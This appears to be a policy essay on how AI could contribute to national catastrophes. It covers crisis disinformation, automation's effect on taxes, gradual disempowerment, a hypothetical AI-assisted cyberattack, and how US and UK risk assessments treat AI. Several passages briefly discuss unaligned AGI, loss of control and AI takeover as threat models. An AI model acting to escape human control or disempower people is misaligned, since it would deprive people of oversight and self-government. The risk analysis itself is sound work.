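### False information in a crisis

In an emergency, people need to agree on a few basic facts, such as which areas are safe and whether the banks are open. An adversary could use AI to send out thousands of forged orders, videos and announcements, each aimed at a different group. The resulting false beliefs can do real damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the classic example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail.

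Such confusion would affect the armed forces if reservists ignored genuine call-up orders, or if voters refused to believe that an attack had happened. Kilian also worries about intelligence agencies. Their analysts have far more data than they can read, which is a strong reason to let AI select what matters, but they may mistake its speed and scale for accuracy. If allied agencies stop trusting one another's judgement, governments lose an important means of calming a crisis.

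Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that AI manipulation of elections, which many had thought imminent, had not materialised. But an election campaign lasts for months, which gives journalists time to expose a forgery, whereas a bank panic or a missile alert may be over in hours. Authorities can set up authenticated messages and emergency radio in advance, but it takes much longer to persuade people to trust them.

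### Jobs and tax revenue

If AI became cheap and good enough to do most office work, many firms would have a reason to cut staff at about the same time. People who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts other firms. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy and that workers' pay accounts for about 60% of it. In their simplified model, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not prove that workers were safe.

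AI's effect on tax revenue depends on how a government taxes wages and capital. Suppose it takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from capital. When workers receive 60% of national income and capital receives the rest, the government collects 24% of national income. If the workers' share falls to 20%, it collects only 18%. To collect as much as before, the economy would have to grow by a third, or the government would have to raise its tax on capital to 22.5%.

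A government could probably manage a fall in employment caused by AI if it had enough time. If the fall were sudden, spending on benefits would rise at once, while the legislature was still debating taxes. The defence ministry might lose money for equipment it had already ordered, and serious unrest could bring requests for troops. Recruitment would probably become easier at first, since armies tend to attract more applicants when civilian jobs are scarce.

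Retraining and payments to the unemployed would soften the shock. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments lose the influence they had as taxpayers.

### Concentration of power

Rulers have always needed taxpayers to fund them, officials to carry out their decisions, and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government could escape this dependence by using AI for administration, surveillance and force. They cite as evidence states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, shows that this is not inevitable.

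A company or a faction could also gain such power. Kilian warns that governments hurrying to keep up with foreign rivals may become dependent on a few AI firms. If a faction used AI to seize power, the armed forces could receive conflicting orders from two authorities. A company could also be able to switch off systems they relied on. An adversary could exploit the confusion in either case. Using competing suppliers would reduce the danger from a company. To guard against a faction, a country could require human officers to approve any use of force at home, and give its courts and legislature enough technical staff to question what the AI systems do.

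### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a coup or an AI takeover, through a process Kulveit and colleagues call *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken.

A firm may let AI choose its suppliers because the software decides faster. Rivals that insist on human approval fall behind and have to drop it. Ministries also hand decisions to AI because they fear foreign competitors, while the firms use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions. Each decision may be sensible for the organisation that makes it.

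People might remain rich while losing influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. A defence ministry might not notice its loss of influence until it had to overrule its software, perhaps to halt an operation or run its supply depots by hand, and found that none of its staff still knew how.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

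Jedlička objects that such accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that corrects them. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing are likely to organise, and some will fight back. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that companies would use their economic power to weaken political and cultural resistance. Jedlička still expects serious conflict, and thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt break in society, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

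The objection is a reason to think a quiet, uninterrupted decline is less likely. But it gives defence planners little reason for reassurance, because mass resistance could also be a shock.

### How slow decline makes a sudden shock worse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which happen in a single event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until they cross a threshold. Chin compares the second kind to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading had spread through American markets over several years. Then one very large sell order set off a wave of algorithmic selling, and in less than half an hour share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. Because the market recovered so quickly, the crash illustrates the mechanism better than it illustrates a catastrophe.

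Spare capacity can hide a decline in the ability to recover from an attack. Suppose a region's hospitals have fuel for five days of backup power, and engineers can restore the electricity grid four days after an attack. The electricity company then automates its control rooms and dismisses people who knew how to run the grid by hand. If repairs now take five days, the backup fuel still lasts until the grid is restored, so the early cuts seem harmless. But if further cuts lengthen repairs to eight days, the same attack leaves the hospitals without power for three days.

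Skills may disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in training for tasks that they think AI will soon take over. Repeated accidents would also drain money that a country might need later. Jackson cites plausible AI incidents that would each cost millions to billions of dollars. Each would be far smaller than a global catastrophe, but a large number of them could be ruinous. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, almost a quarter of companies using AI said they made at least moderate use of AI agents, but only one in five had mature rules for governing them.

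### A cyberattack during a crisis overseas

Suppose country A has promised to defend a distant ally, and country B is massing troops on the ally's border. Country A starts loading its forces onto ships. B's hackers, helped by AI, are already inside the networks of several of A's power companies, and they now shut down substations and corrupt the software that controls them. The power companies have cut their manual crews, so repairs take eight days instead of four.

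Batteries in telephone masts and bank branches run down, and card terminals and cash machines stop working in the blacked-out regions. Shops with food on the shelves cannot take payment, and lorry drivers cannot buy fuel. The malware spreads to companies that B never meant to attack, as the NotPetya worm did in 2017. Forged announcements claim the banks have lost their customers' savings, so people elsewhere in the country queue to withdraw cash.

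Local authorities ask for generators, fuel tankers and soldiers, but the army had set aside many of these for the deployment. Some reservists stay at home to look after their families. The ports and railways that the army needs also run on civilian power. The deployment slips by three weeks, and B has to decide whether to invade before A recovers. A's leaders have to work out who attacked them and whether to retaliate.

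In the table, "established" links have happened before or follow directly from how the equipment works. "Plausible" links involve known weaknesses, but on a larger scale or in a new combination. "Speculative" links depend on decisions that no government has yet faced in these circumstances.

| Link | Status | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps hackers find and exploit flaws | Established | Defenders repair the flaws first |
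| A cyberattack cuts power locally for hours, as in Ukraine in 2015 | Established | Separate networks and manual controls |
| The blackout covers several regions for more than a week | Plausible | Spare parts and trained repair crews |
| Electronic payments stop where the power is out | Established | Backup power, cash reserves and offline payments |
| Forged messages spread panic | Plausible | Official channels that people already trust |
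| The government uses troops and military transport at home | Established | Civilian emergency reserves |
| The overseas deployment slips by weeks | Plausible | Forces and supplies already near the ally |
| B invades because of the delay | Speculative | Allied forces strong enough to hold out |
| Retaliation leads to nuclear war | Speculative | Time to identify the attacker, and direct contact between governments |

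The Federation of American Scientists warns in general terms that cyber incidents can spread through infrastructure and raise the risk of escalation in a crisis. The links from payments to the deployment are inferred mainly from how systems depend on each other.

Long chains of events are less likely than they seem when told as a story. Suppose, for illustration, that every established link is certain to follow, each plausible link has a 1 in 2 chance and each speculative link has a 1 in 10 chance. Then 1 attack in 8 would delay the deployment, 1 in 80 would lead to the invasion and 1 in 800 would end in nuclear war. The delay doesn't require panic, and leaving that link out doubles all three chances. B would also choose when to attack, probably in a week when A's forces were already stretched, which would make several links more likely at once.

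### The dispute over abrupt and slow change

The faster AI changes society, the less time institutions have to prepare for these shocks. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the case for abrupt change into three claims. The first is that AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, speeding up its own progress. The second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence. The third is that superintelligence will then transform the world almost at once, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade.

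In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposing case. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because inventing new methods, developing them into products and getting people to adopt those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. By "normal" they mean comparable to other major technologies such as electricity or the internet.

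Their argument holds even if AI progress does not slow down. In the later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that even an AI able to improve itself could not remove obstacles outside its own design, such as laws, user habits and slow institutions. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. Because AI does harm only when somebody uses it, people have many chances to intervene. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan concludes that society has work to do on catastrophic risks but is on track. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting were less confident and thought the American government was underprepared.

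The two sides therefore disagree most about Williams's third claim. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises recent evidence, which bears mainly on the first. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined research at the AI company Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in progress there. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics in that a machine can check its results and practise thousands of times. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

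By contrast, the writer Ramez Naam points to OpenAI data showing AI automating only short pieces of the research process. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each further gain costs more. If that continues, limits on money and computing power could prevent runaway feedback.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and METR's estimate weakens that judgement. It doesn't undermine their main argument for slow change, because faster research inside one company is little evidence of how soon hospitals, power companies and ministries will change. Higher test scores can't settle that question either. A better measure is the delay between AI first being able to do an important job and most organisations trusting it with that job. If the delay shrinks to months, even where mistakes are dangerous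 and the law requires human approval, that would seriously weaken the case for slow change. The case for abrupt change would be similarly weakened if such organisations remained in trials for years while capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that governments track how quickly AI spreads, how long it can work alone, how much it contributes to AI research and whether it is gaining dangerous dual-use abilities. It wants officials to tie these indicators to particular decisions in advance.

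Slow adoption of AI would give workers, tax authorities and ministries time to adjust, but it offers less protection against cyberattacks and biological attacks, which require only one capable group to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that slow adoption is not enough and recommend building resilience against catastrophic risks. If change is abrupt, the clearest evidence of it will come late, leaving little time to act.

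## How official risk assessments compare AI with nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards

American and British officials have both tried to compare AI with older dangers. The American assessment does not rank hazards by probability, while the British government scores each kind of sudden emergency separately for likelihood and impact. Neither method has produced an official likelihood for an AI catastrophe.

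Congress ordered the American comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment. The Secretary must regularly consult experts on the hazards the Act covers, from pandemics to emerging technologies. The two officials must also add a strategy for protecting civilians to the government's disaster plans and test it in a national exercise.

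Willis and colleagues at RAND carried out the assessment, which was published at the end of October 2024, according to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). They took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. They reviewed only unclassified research, so their findings exclude any classified evidence that intelligence agencies may have.

### Six hazards and four kinds of harm

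Willis and colleagues assess deaths, ecosystem instability, societal instability and reduced human capability. They sort deaths by order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", and grade ecosystem damage from slight degradation to destruction. Their idea of human capability comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and includes health, ties to other people and control over one's surroundings.

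Reduced capability matters most for AI, because people disempowered by machines might still be alive, well fed and surrounded by healthy forests. Willis and colleagues deliberately defined the category loosely, since measuring it precisely would require agreement about what it means to be human, so nobody can say how much lost capability is as bad as 100 million deaths.

They also focus on direct effects. This approach works better for asteroids than for AI, because they expect most of the harm from AI to come through other hazards. The table summarizes their findings on all six hazards.

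| Hazard | Main consequences | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens nuclear, pandemic and climate risks; could destabilise institutions and disempower people | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
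| Severe pandemic | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones and laboratory accidents | Increasing |
| Climate change | Deaths, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation from an object about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or decreasing |
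| Supervolcano | Damage to the environment and ecosystems, then to societies | 6.7 in 100,000 a year | Clear proof that eruptions happen, but timing and global effects are uncertain | Constant |

The figures in the likelihood column measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the hazards. One is a yearly rate, another covers a century, and a third is the chance of passing a temperature threshold. Over a 30-year planning period, the supervolcano figure works out to about a 0.2% chance.

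### Why the American assessment avoids a ranking

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not centring the assessment on probabilities. First, evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and they doubt that even a carefully structured expert survey would produce reliable figures for very new or poorly understood ones. Second, the hazards arise from very different processes. Supervolcanoes and asteroids caused catastrophes long before people existed. People have lived with pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons for decades or centuries, while AI is new and has caused no catastrophe. In their view, comparing all six mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

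They instead write a *storyline* for each hazard, which traces its causes and consequences much as Chin's pathway models do. A storyline shows which links scientists do and do not understand, but not which hazard a finance ministry should give more money.

The probabilities that Willis and colleagues do report vary in quality.

A *supereruption* ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about 100 times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. Geologists have identified 47, the latest in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago. Erosion and burial have destroyed the traces of an unknown number of others, so the figure of 6.7 in 100,000 is less exact than it looks. Nuclear war has almost no past cases to count. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, within a range of 0.3% to 3%, while other analysts have been completely confident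 that no such war is coming. Estimates of AI risk have neither a geological record nor decades of debate over numbers to draw on.

Willis and colleagues place the hazards on a chart rather than ranking them. One axis shows how far the damage would spread and the other shows the quality of the evidence, with positions based on judgement rather than measurement. Small asteroids and hurricanes strengthened by climate change would cause regional damage and are fairly well understood, so FEMA can plan for them with methods it already has. AI appears twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once as "unaligned AGI", meaning AGI that pursues goals in conflict with people's.

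The chart supports a recommendation to develop plans when the evidence is adequate. If governments applied that advice strictly to AI, they could delay planning indefinitely, because the most convincing evidence of an AI catastrophe would come only when one occurred. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by also recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove.

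### AI as a risk amplifier

The assessment's central finding on AI is that it mainly makes other hazards more likely or more severe, "like pouring gas on a fire". Unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon, AI has no destructive physical force of its own. Willis and colleagues describe two routes to catastrophe. Someone may use AI to cause one deliberately, or people may give AI influence over critical systems and it may do something they did not want.

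In the nuclear case, they think a badly designed system launching a weapon by itself is the least likely danger, and a decision-support system wrongly reporting an attack to a human commander is much more likely. Their evidence on pandemics is thinner. One of their main examples is an experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery model to reward toxicity, and it generated designs for possible chemical weapons. Chemicals do not spread from person to person, and one of the researchers noted that someone would still have to make the molecules.

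Willis and colleagues' example from finance is also far from catastrophic. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day. It would take about 23,000 such losses to reach $10 trillion, the upper figure in Bostrom and Ćirković's test for a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues accept that whether such disruptions grow into a catastrophe depends on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are.

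AI can be a very large risk even if it only amplifies other hazards. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1%, as Hellman estimates, and AI raises it to 1.2%, the extra 0.2 percentage points would be about 30 times the yearly chance of a supereruption. In a list of separate hazards, however, that increase would appear under nuclear war, so AI might look harmless.

AI could also reduce the other risks, for instance by speeding up vaccine development or finding dangerous asteroids. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend considering *net risk*, the risk that remains after counting a technology's benefits and any precautions. They do not calculate it for AI, and it could differ between hazards, since better vaccines would not prevent a false missile warning.

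The amplifier finding also depends on setting aside the possibility of an AI takeover. Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, and they consider its likelihood over a century unknowable. This is the weakest part of their case. The footnote to the 30-year claim cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper asking whether the sudden appearance of new abilities in language models is a mirage. Neither subject determines what AI will be able to do in the 2050s. The assessment's examples of large language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which later systems have far surpassed. The lack of compelling evidence in 2024 left the risk uncertain and did not assure planners that the next 30 years would be safe.

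### Whether the risk from AI is rising

Willis and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the risk from AI is increasing. In the text of their final chapter, they judge that nuclear, pandemic and climate hazards appear to be increasing, but that uncertainties about AI make any change in its risk difficult to determine with confidence. Yet they list the risk from AI as "increasing" in the accompanying table. The label "uncertain" was available, but they did not use it for any of the six hazards. In a table in the AI chapter, they state that the risks will continue to grow over the next decade, whereas in the text they write that this "might" happen.

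The summary comes closest to reconciling these statements. It includes AI among the hazards whose risk appears to be growing and expresses doubt only about the size of the change.

Even the direction in which the risk is changing is less certain than the table suggests. More organisations will use more capable AI, so more things can go wrong, but each use may become safer. If use triples while the chance of a serious failure per use halves, the total risk rises by 50%. If that chance instead falls by three-quarters, the total risk drops by 25%. The table lists international agreement and safer technology as possible reasons for a decrease. The evidence supports the claim that societies are becoming more exposed to AI, but whether this makes them less safe depends on precautions that governments and companies have yet to take.

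### Recovering from an AI catastrophe

The second weak point is the lack of options for dealing with an AI disaster after it happens. For each hazard, Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent it, interrupt it, limit the damage and recover. In the AI column, they leave the entry for limiting damage blank and mark response and recovery "not applicable". They explain that AI could lead to catastrophe through so many undefined pathways that reviewing how society might recover from each would be impractical.

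This fits badly with the amplifier finding. If AI helps someone design a virus, hospitals will need much the same tests, treatments and vaccines as for one designed without it. The assessment recommends faster development of medical countermeasures against pandemics, and stocks of food and medicine in case of nuclear war. Both would still help if AI had contributed to the disaster. The assessment also notes in its final chapter that civil defence and stronger government capacity would help against many, and possibly all, of the hazards.

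"Not applicable" is easier to defend for unaligned AGI, since a system able to overpower humanity might also prevent any recovery. But people could lose control of AI on a smaller scale, for example in the systems that run one country's electricity grid. Engineers would then need manual controls and clean copies of the software. Willis and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to modify or roll back AI systems, but they list this under interrupting a catastrophe rather than recovering from one. A budget based directly on their table would include no money for AI recovery.

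### How Britain scores its risks

The British government uses a common scale. It maintains an internal National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publishes an external version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 in seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. They also place its likelihood in one of five bands, ranging from below 0.2% to above 25%. They consider the next two years for attacks, because hostile threats can change quickly, and the next five years for accidents and natural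 hazards.

A new pandemic has a likelihood of 5–25% and the top impact score. The scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill. A national power failure has the same impact score but is much less likely.

This method works poorly for global catastrophes because its impact scale stops at 5. A long national blackout and a war that killed half the population would get the same score. The method also excludes highly unlikely extremes, which removes many of the cases that would set back civilisation.

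A method paper for an earlier NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, explains how officials decided which risks to include. An event had to be a credible possibility within two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. An attack could instead qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry it out and that Britain was vulnerable. Officials could also leave out a risk if its impact was too small, a likelier risk had similar effects, the description was too specific or there was not enough evidence to assess it. They kept excluded risks under review.

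The paper also misstates 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. The correct percentage is 0.001%.

Applying the floor to the American figures gives some odd results. A supereruption somewhere in the world is almost seven times as likely as the floor, while a 3 km asteroid impact is 100 times less likely. A 30-metre asteroid, large enough to devastate a city, hits the Earth about once a century. But Britain covers only about 0.05% of the planet's surface, so its chance of a direct hit is roughly 1 in 200,000 a year, which is below the floor.

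The floor also applies regardless of how many people would die. An event with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million people, has an expected toll of 690 deaths a year. If it were slightly less likely, it would fall below the floor, even though many smaller emergencies with a lower expected toll would be above it.

AI is hard to assess under these rules for a different reason, because officials need a probability to compare with the minimum and Willis and colleagues found little evidence for estimating one. Under the earlier British rules, that lack of evidence was itself a reason to exclude a risk.

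### Britain's separate treatment of AI

The UK government currently classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, including climate change and AI. Officials assess these risks by a different method from the one they use for pandemics and power failures, so AI has no separate entry on the chart that shows those hazards.

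The officials responsible for each sudden risk must still show how chronic risks affect it. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. This approach resembles RAND's idea of an amplifier, and it assigns the analysis to people who know the hazard being amplified.

However, the broad likelihood bands can hide the result. Suppose AI raises the chance of each of ten unrelated emergencies from 2% to 3%. Each stays in the 1–5% band, so the chart doesn't change, but the chance that at least one will happen rises from about 18% to 26%.

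The word "chronic" also suits a slow loss of jobs or skills better than an AI system escaping human control, which could cause an emergency within hours. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister, replied that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, already included them (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Narayan, the minister at that department, added in March that many experts take the possibility seriously and that the government's AI Security Institute is researching it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

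The British government has considered the danger of losing control of AI, but its emergency planners cannot compare it with a pandemic on the risk register's chart. This matters less for response than for prevention, because Britain prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. The 2026 register also has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which officials added after the worldwide computer outage of July 2024. Generators bought for a blackout will work just as well if AI caused it, but they will not stop a company from deploying an unsafe system.

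### The effect of a short horizon

According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, the NSRA's designers extended an existing assessment to cover 20 years. The later method paper used a two-year period, and the current register uses two or five years.

The choice of time horizon would hardly affect the ranking of risks if they all stayed constant, but it matters a great deal when one of them is growing. It would matter, for example, if an established hazard had a steady 1% chance of happening each year, while a new one started at 0.05% and doubled annually.

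| Horizon | Established hazard | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 5 years | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| 8 years | 7.7% | 12.2% |

An emergency planner using either British time horizon would put the established hazard first, but a defence ministry ordering a ship that will serve for 30 years should worry more about the new one. Nobody knows whether AI risk is growing in this way. If it is, a five-year assessment could not show it until late.

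Critics raised related objections before the current rules. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the NSRA did not sufficiently explore low-probability, high-impact risks or risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Hilton drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and on Britain's preparations for COVID-19. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) wanted the government to study how hazards interact, because several hazards could together cause a catastrophe even if none would alone.

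New Zealand has had a similar debate. The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued in 2023 that national risk assessments should include global catastrophic and existential risks. They recommended longer time horizons and wider consultation with experts and the public, because officials often prepare these assessments in private. Wider consultation would reveal the choices that keep a risk out of an assessment, though it would not supply the missing data on AI.

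Organisations outside government are freer to include hazards without scoring them. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Report 2026* (2026) contains essays by named experts, including one on "tipping points", thresholds beyond which parts of Earth's climate or ecosystems could change abruptly. Garcia's discussion of military AI is part of the same project. Signed essays show readers whose judgement they are relying on, but they give planners no common measure for deciding whether to prioritise climate change or AI.

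### The argument over a single scale

Governments have limited money, so they compare hazards whenever they set a budget, even if only implicitly. A common scale makes the comparison visible and lets people challenge it. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, favour combining separate lines of research in this way to inform practical decisions.

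A scale can be useful even without a firm probability for AI. Suppose a supereruption and an AI catastrophe would each kill 100 million people. With an annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000, the supereruption would cause an average of 6,700 deaths a year. If the annual probability of the AI catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100, its average toll is between 100 and 1 million deaths a year, which is too wide a range to rank the two hazards.

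On these assumptions, AI is a greater danger than a supereruption if the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is above about 1 in 15,000. Officials who cannot agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that threshold. Their spending decisions would also depend on what the money could achieve. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, but they list several ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely. AI could therefore deserve more spending even if the two risks were equal.

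The main objection to a shared scale is that it hides differences in the strength of the evidence. A score for river flooding can draw on long records of past floods, while a score for AI would come largely from judgement. The House of Commons Defence Committee made a broader criticism of the government's tiered ranking of threats. Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’* reports that the committee thought it wrong to assume that anyone can reliably predict whether a potential threat will become a real one.

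Risks that amplify other risks are also hard to count. If AI contributes to a fifth of the risk of nuclear war, listing that share under both AI and nuclear war counts it twice, while listing it only under nuclear war hides AI's contribution. A single score would also conceal a judgement about how many deaths are equivalent to a permanent loss of self-government, which is a question of values that no calculation can settle.

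These objections apply more strongly to giving AI a single number than to comparing it with other hazards. Officials could give a range of probabilities for AI, state how good the evidence is and separately record how AI affects other hazards. The chart would be harder to read than the British one, but it would show which parts of the ranking are guesswork.

### American preparations since 2024

The RAND assessment met only the Act's initial requirements. It was meant as a foundation for the civilian protection strategy and the national exercise, in which officials would test and revise the strategy. Those duties fall partly on FEMA, which has reported staff shortages and insufficient disaster funds in recent years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

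President Trump's FEMA Review Council issued its final recommendations in May 2026. They would give states more of the work of managing emergencies, as would a reform bill in Congress. That may work for a hurricane, when unaffected states can send crews and supplies to their neighbours, but in a global catastrophe every state could need help at the same time.

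## What long-range defence trend reports and scenarios say about AI

Britain's emergency planners look two to five years ahead, but a new warship may serve for 30 years. To plan for that longer period, defence ministries use trend reports, which describe how the world might change over several decades. The Ministry of Defence has published seven editions of *Global Strategic Trends*, the first in 2003 and the latest in 2024. Its analysts saw early that AI would change combat, but they have paid much less attention to the possibility that AI could itself cause a global catastrophe.

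### How a trend report is made

For the first edition, the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre divided the world into seven "dimensions": physical, social, scientific, economic, legal, political and military. It held workshops on each to look for trends, their drivers and their consequences for British defence. More than 100 people contributed, including bankers, climate researchers, a military novelist and a staff member from the Catholic Bishops' Conference.

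The centre then commissioned academic research on particular questions and dropped subjects that were unlikely to matter to the armed forces. Its team could see most of the relevant British intelligence and left out anything that conflicted with it. Other government departments commented on a pilot version in July 2002. The authors worded their most important judgements using verbs from the centre's scale of likelihood, on which "will" meant certainty.

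The seventh edition was a much larger project. Its analysts studied nine regions and five shared spaces, including the oceans, outer space and cyberspace, and looked for recurring patterns. They wrote more than 60 research papers and consulted over 10,000 people. They also used AI to review literature, tried out large language models and checked the models' results. The number of people consulted is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who read the same news do not form fully independent opinions.

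The Ministry of Defence summarised the work in two diagrams. One plots 22 trends by their effect on global security and how uncertain their course is. The positions are subjective, and the ministry advises planners to watch the trends with high impact and high uncertainty most closely. The other is a *cross-impact analysis*, in which analysts judge how strongly each trend influences each of the others. This method suits AI well because it can identify a trend that does little direct damage but makes many others worse.

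The last step is to write scenarios, which show how the trends might combine.

### AI in the first edition

The Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre wrote in 2003 that AI "may technically allow fully independent tactical decision-making" by 2030, without a human in the loop. It expected ethical and legal objections to such systems, and thought they could fundamentally change combat. It also expected remotely controlled weapons to be common in every environment, and many of them to be armed by 2015.

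This was good foresight. Armed forces now have some weapons that choose and attack their own targets, and governments have argued about them at the United Nations for years. But "may" was not on the centre's scale of likelihood, and the prediction could hardly have been wrong even if no such weapon had existed by 2030.

The centre also listed 44 possible shocks, none of which mentions artificial intelligence by name. The closest is "Computers have a widespread autonomous decision making capability". The list gives no details about what the computers would decide or whom they might harm.

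By 2024 this possible shock had become an expected trend. One of the seventh edition's 22 trends is that societies and economies will become increasingly automated and dependent on AI. A planner who had classed autonomous computers as unlikely in 2003 would have needed to reclassify them long before then, but a list of shocks includes no guidance on when to do so.

### What the seventh edition expects of AI

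The Ministry of Defence groups its trends under six drivers: rivalry between powers, population change, climate and environmental damage, new technology, the shift to different industries and energy sources, and inequality, which strains governments. AI falls mainly under technology. The ministry expects it to affect almost every part of life and companies and states to compete harder for a technological lead.

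The seventh edition forecasts that autonomous systems will become more prominent in war, though armed forces will combine them with existing weapons. As AI takes on more advanced decisions, people may come to see machines more as partners than as tools. The report also warns that AI will make information easier to manipulate and therefore crises harder to manage. This danger is similar to that of nuclear powers misreading intelligence about each other.

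The reports predict that machines will do much of the mechanical and mathematical work while people concentrate on creative and strategic decisions. Rapid automation could cause mass unemployment in some sectors, and then instability if governments handle it badly. The predicted division of labour already looks doubtful, because the Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in late 2026 took far more than routine calculation.

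Governments will depend more on data about their citizens. Better sensors could make cities safer and help doctors detect disease, but they would also help states watch and manipulate people. The analysts think AI is developing faster than the rules that govern it. They expect more people to use it for disinformation, including during elections, and governments to need better ways to detect forged video and audio.

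The weakest passage concerns AI that can write its own code or develop itself. The ministry's analysts, looking ahead to 2055, call this "not an implausible development" in the longer term. Their first example of its effects is on computer games, although its main significance for defence lies elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI described a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as having been "instrumental in creating itself". People still directed that work, so it was not runaway self-improvement, but part of what the analysts had left for the longer term had arrived in under two years.

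### AI beside biotechnology, quantum computing and space

The seventh edition does not rank technologies. Its list of trends gives a rough idea of priorities, although the numbers are only labels. AI has its own trend, as does the growing role of companies and other non-state groups in space, but biotechnology and quantum computing do not.

In the detailed chapters, the analysts expect AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology to make biological weapons easier to develop, although they think only the most capable groups will be able to develop the most sophisticated ones. They expect quantum computers to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. Quantum sensors, perhaps combined with AI, might improve underwater detection, which would matter greatly to states that hide nuclear missiles in submarines. Weapons in space could add to the danger from nuclear and other weapons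 of mass effect.

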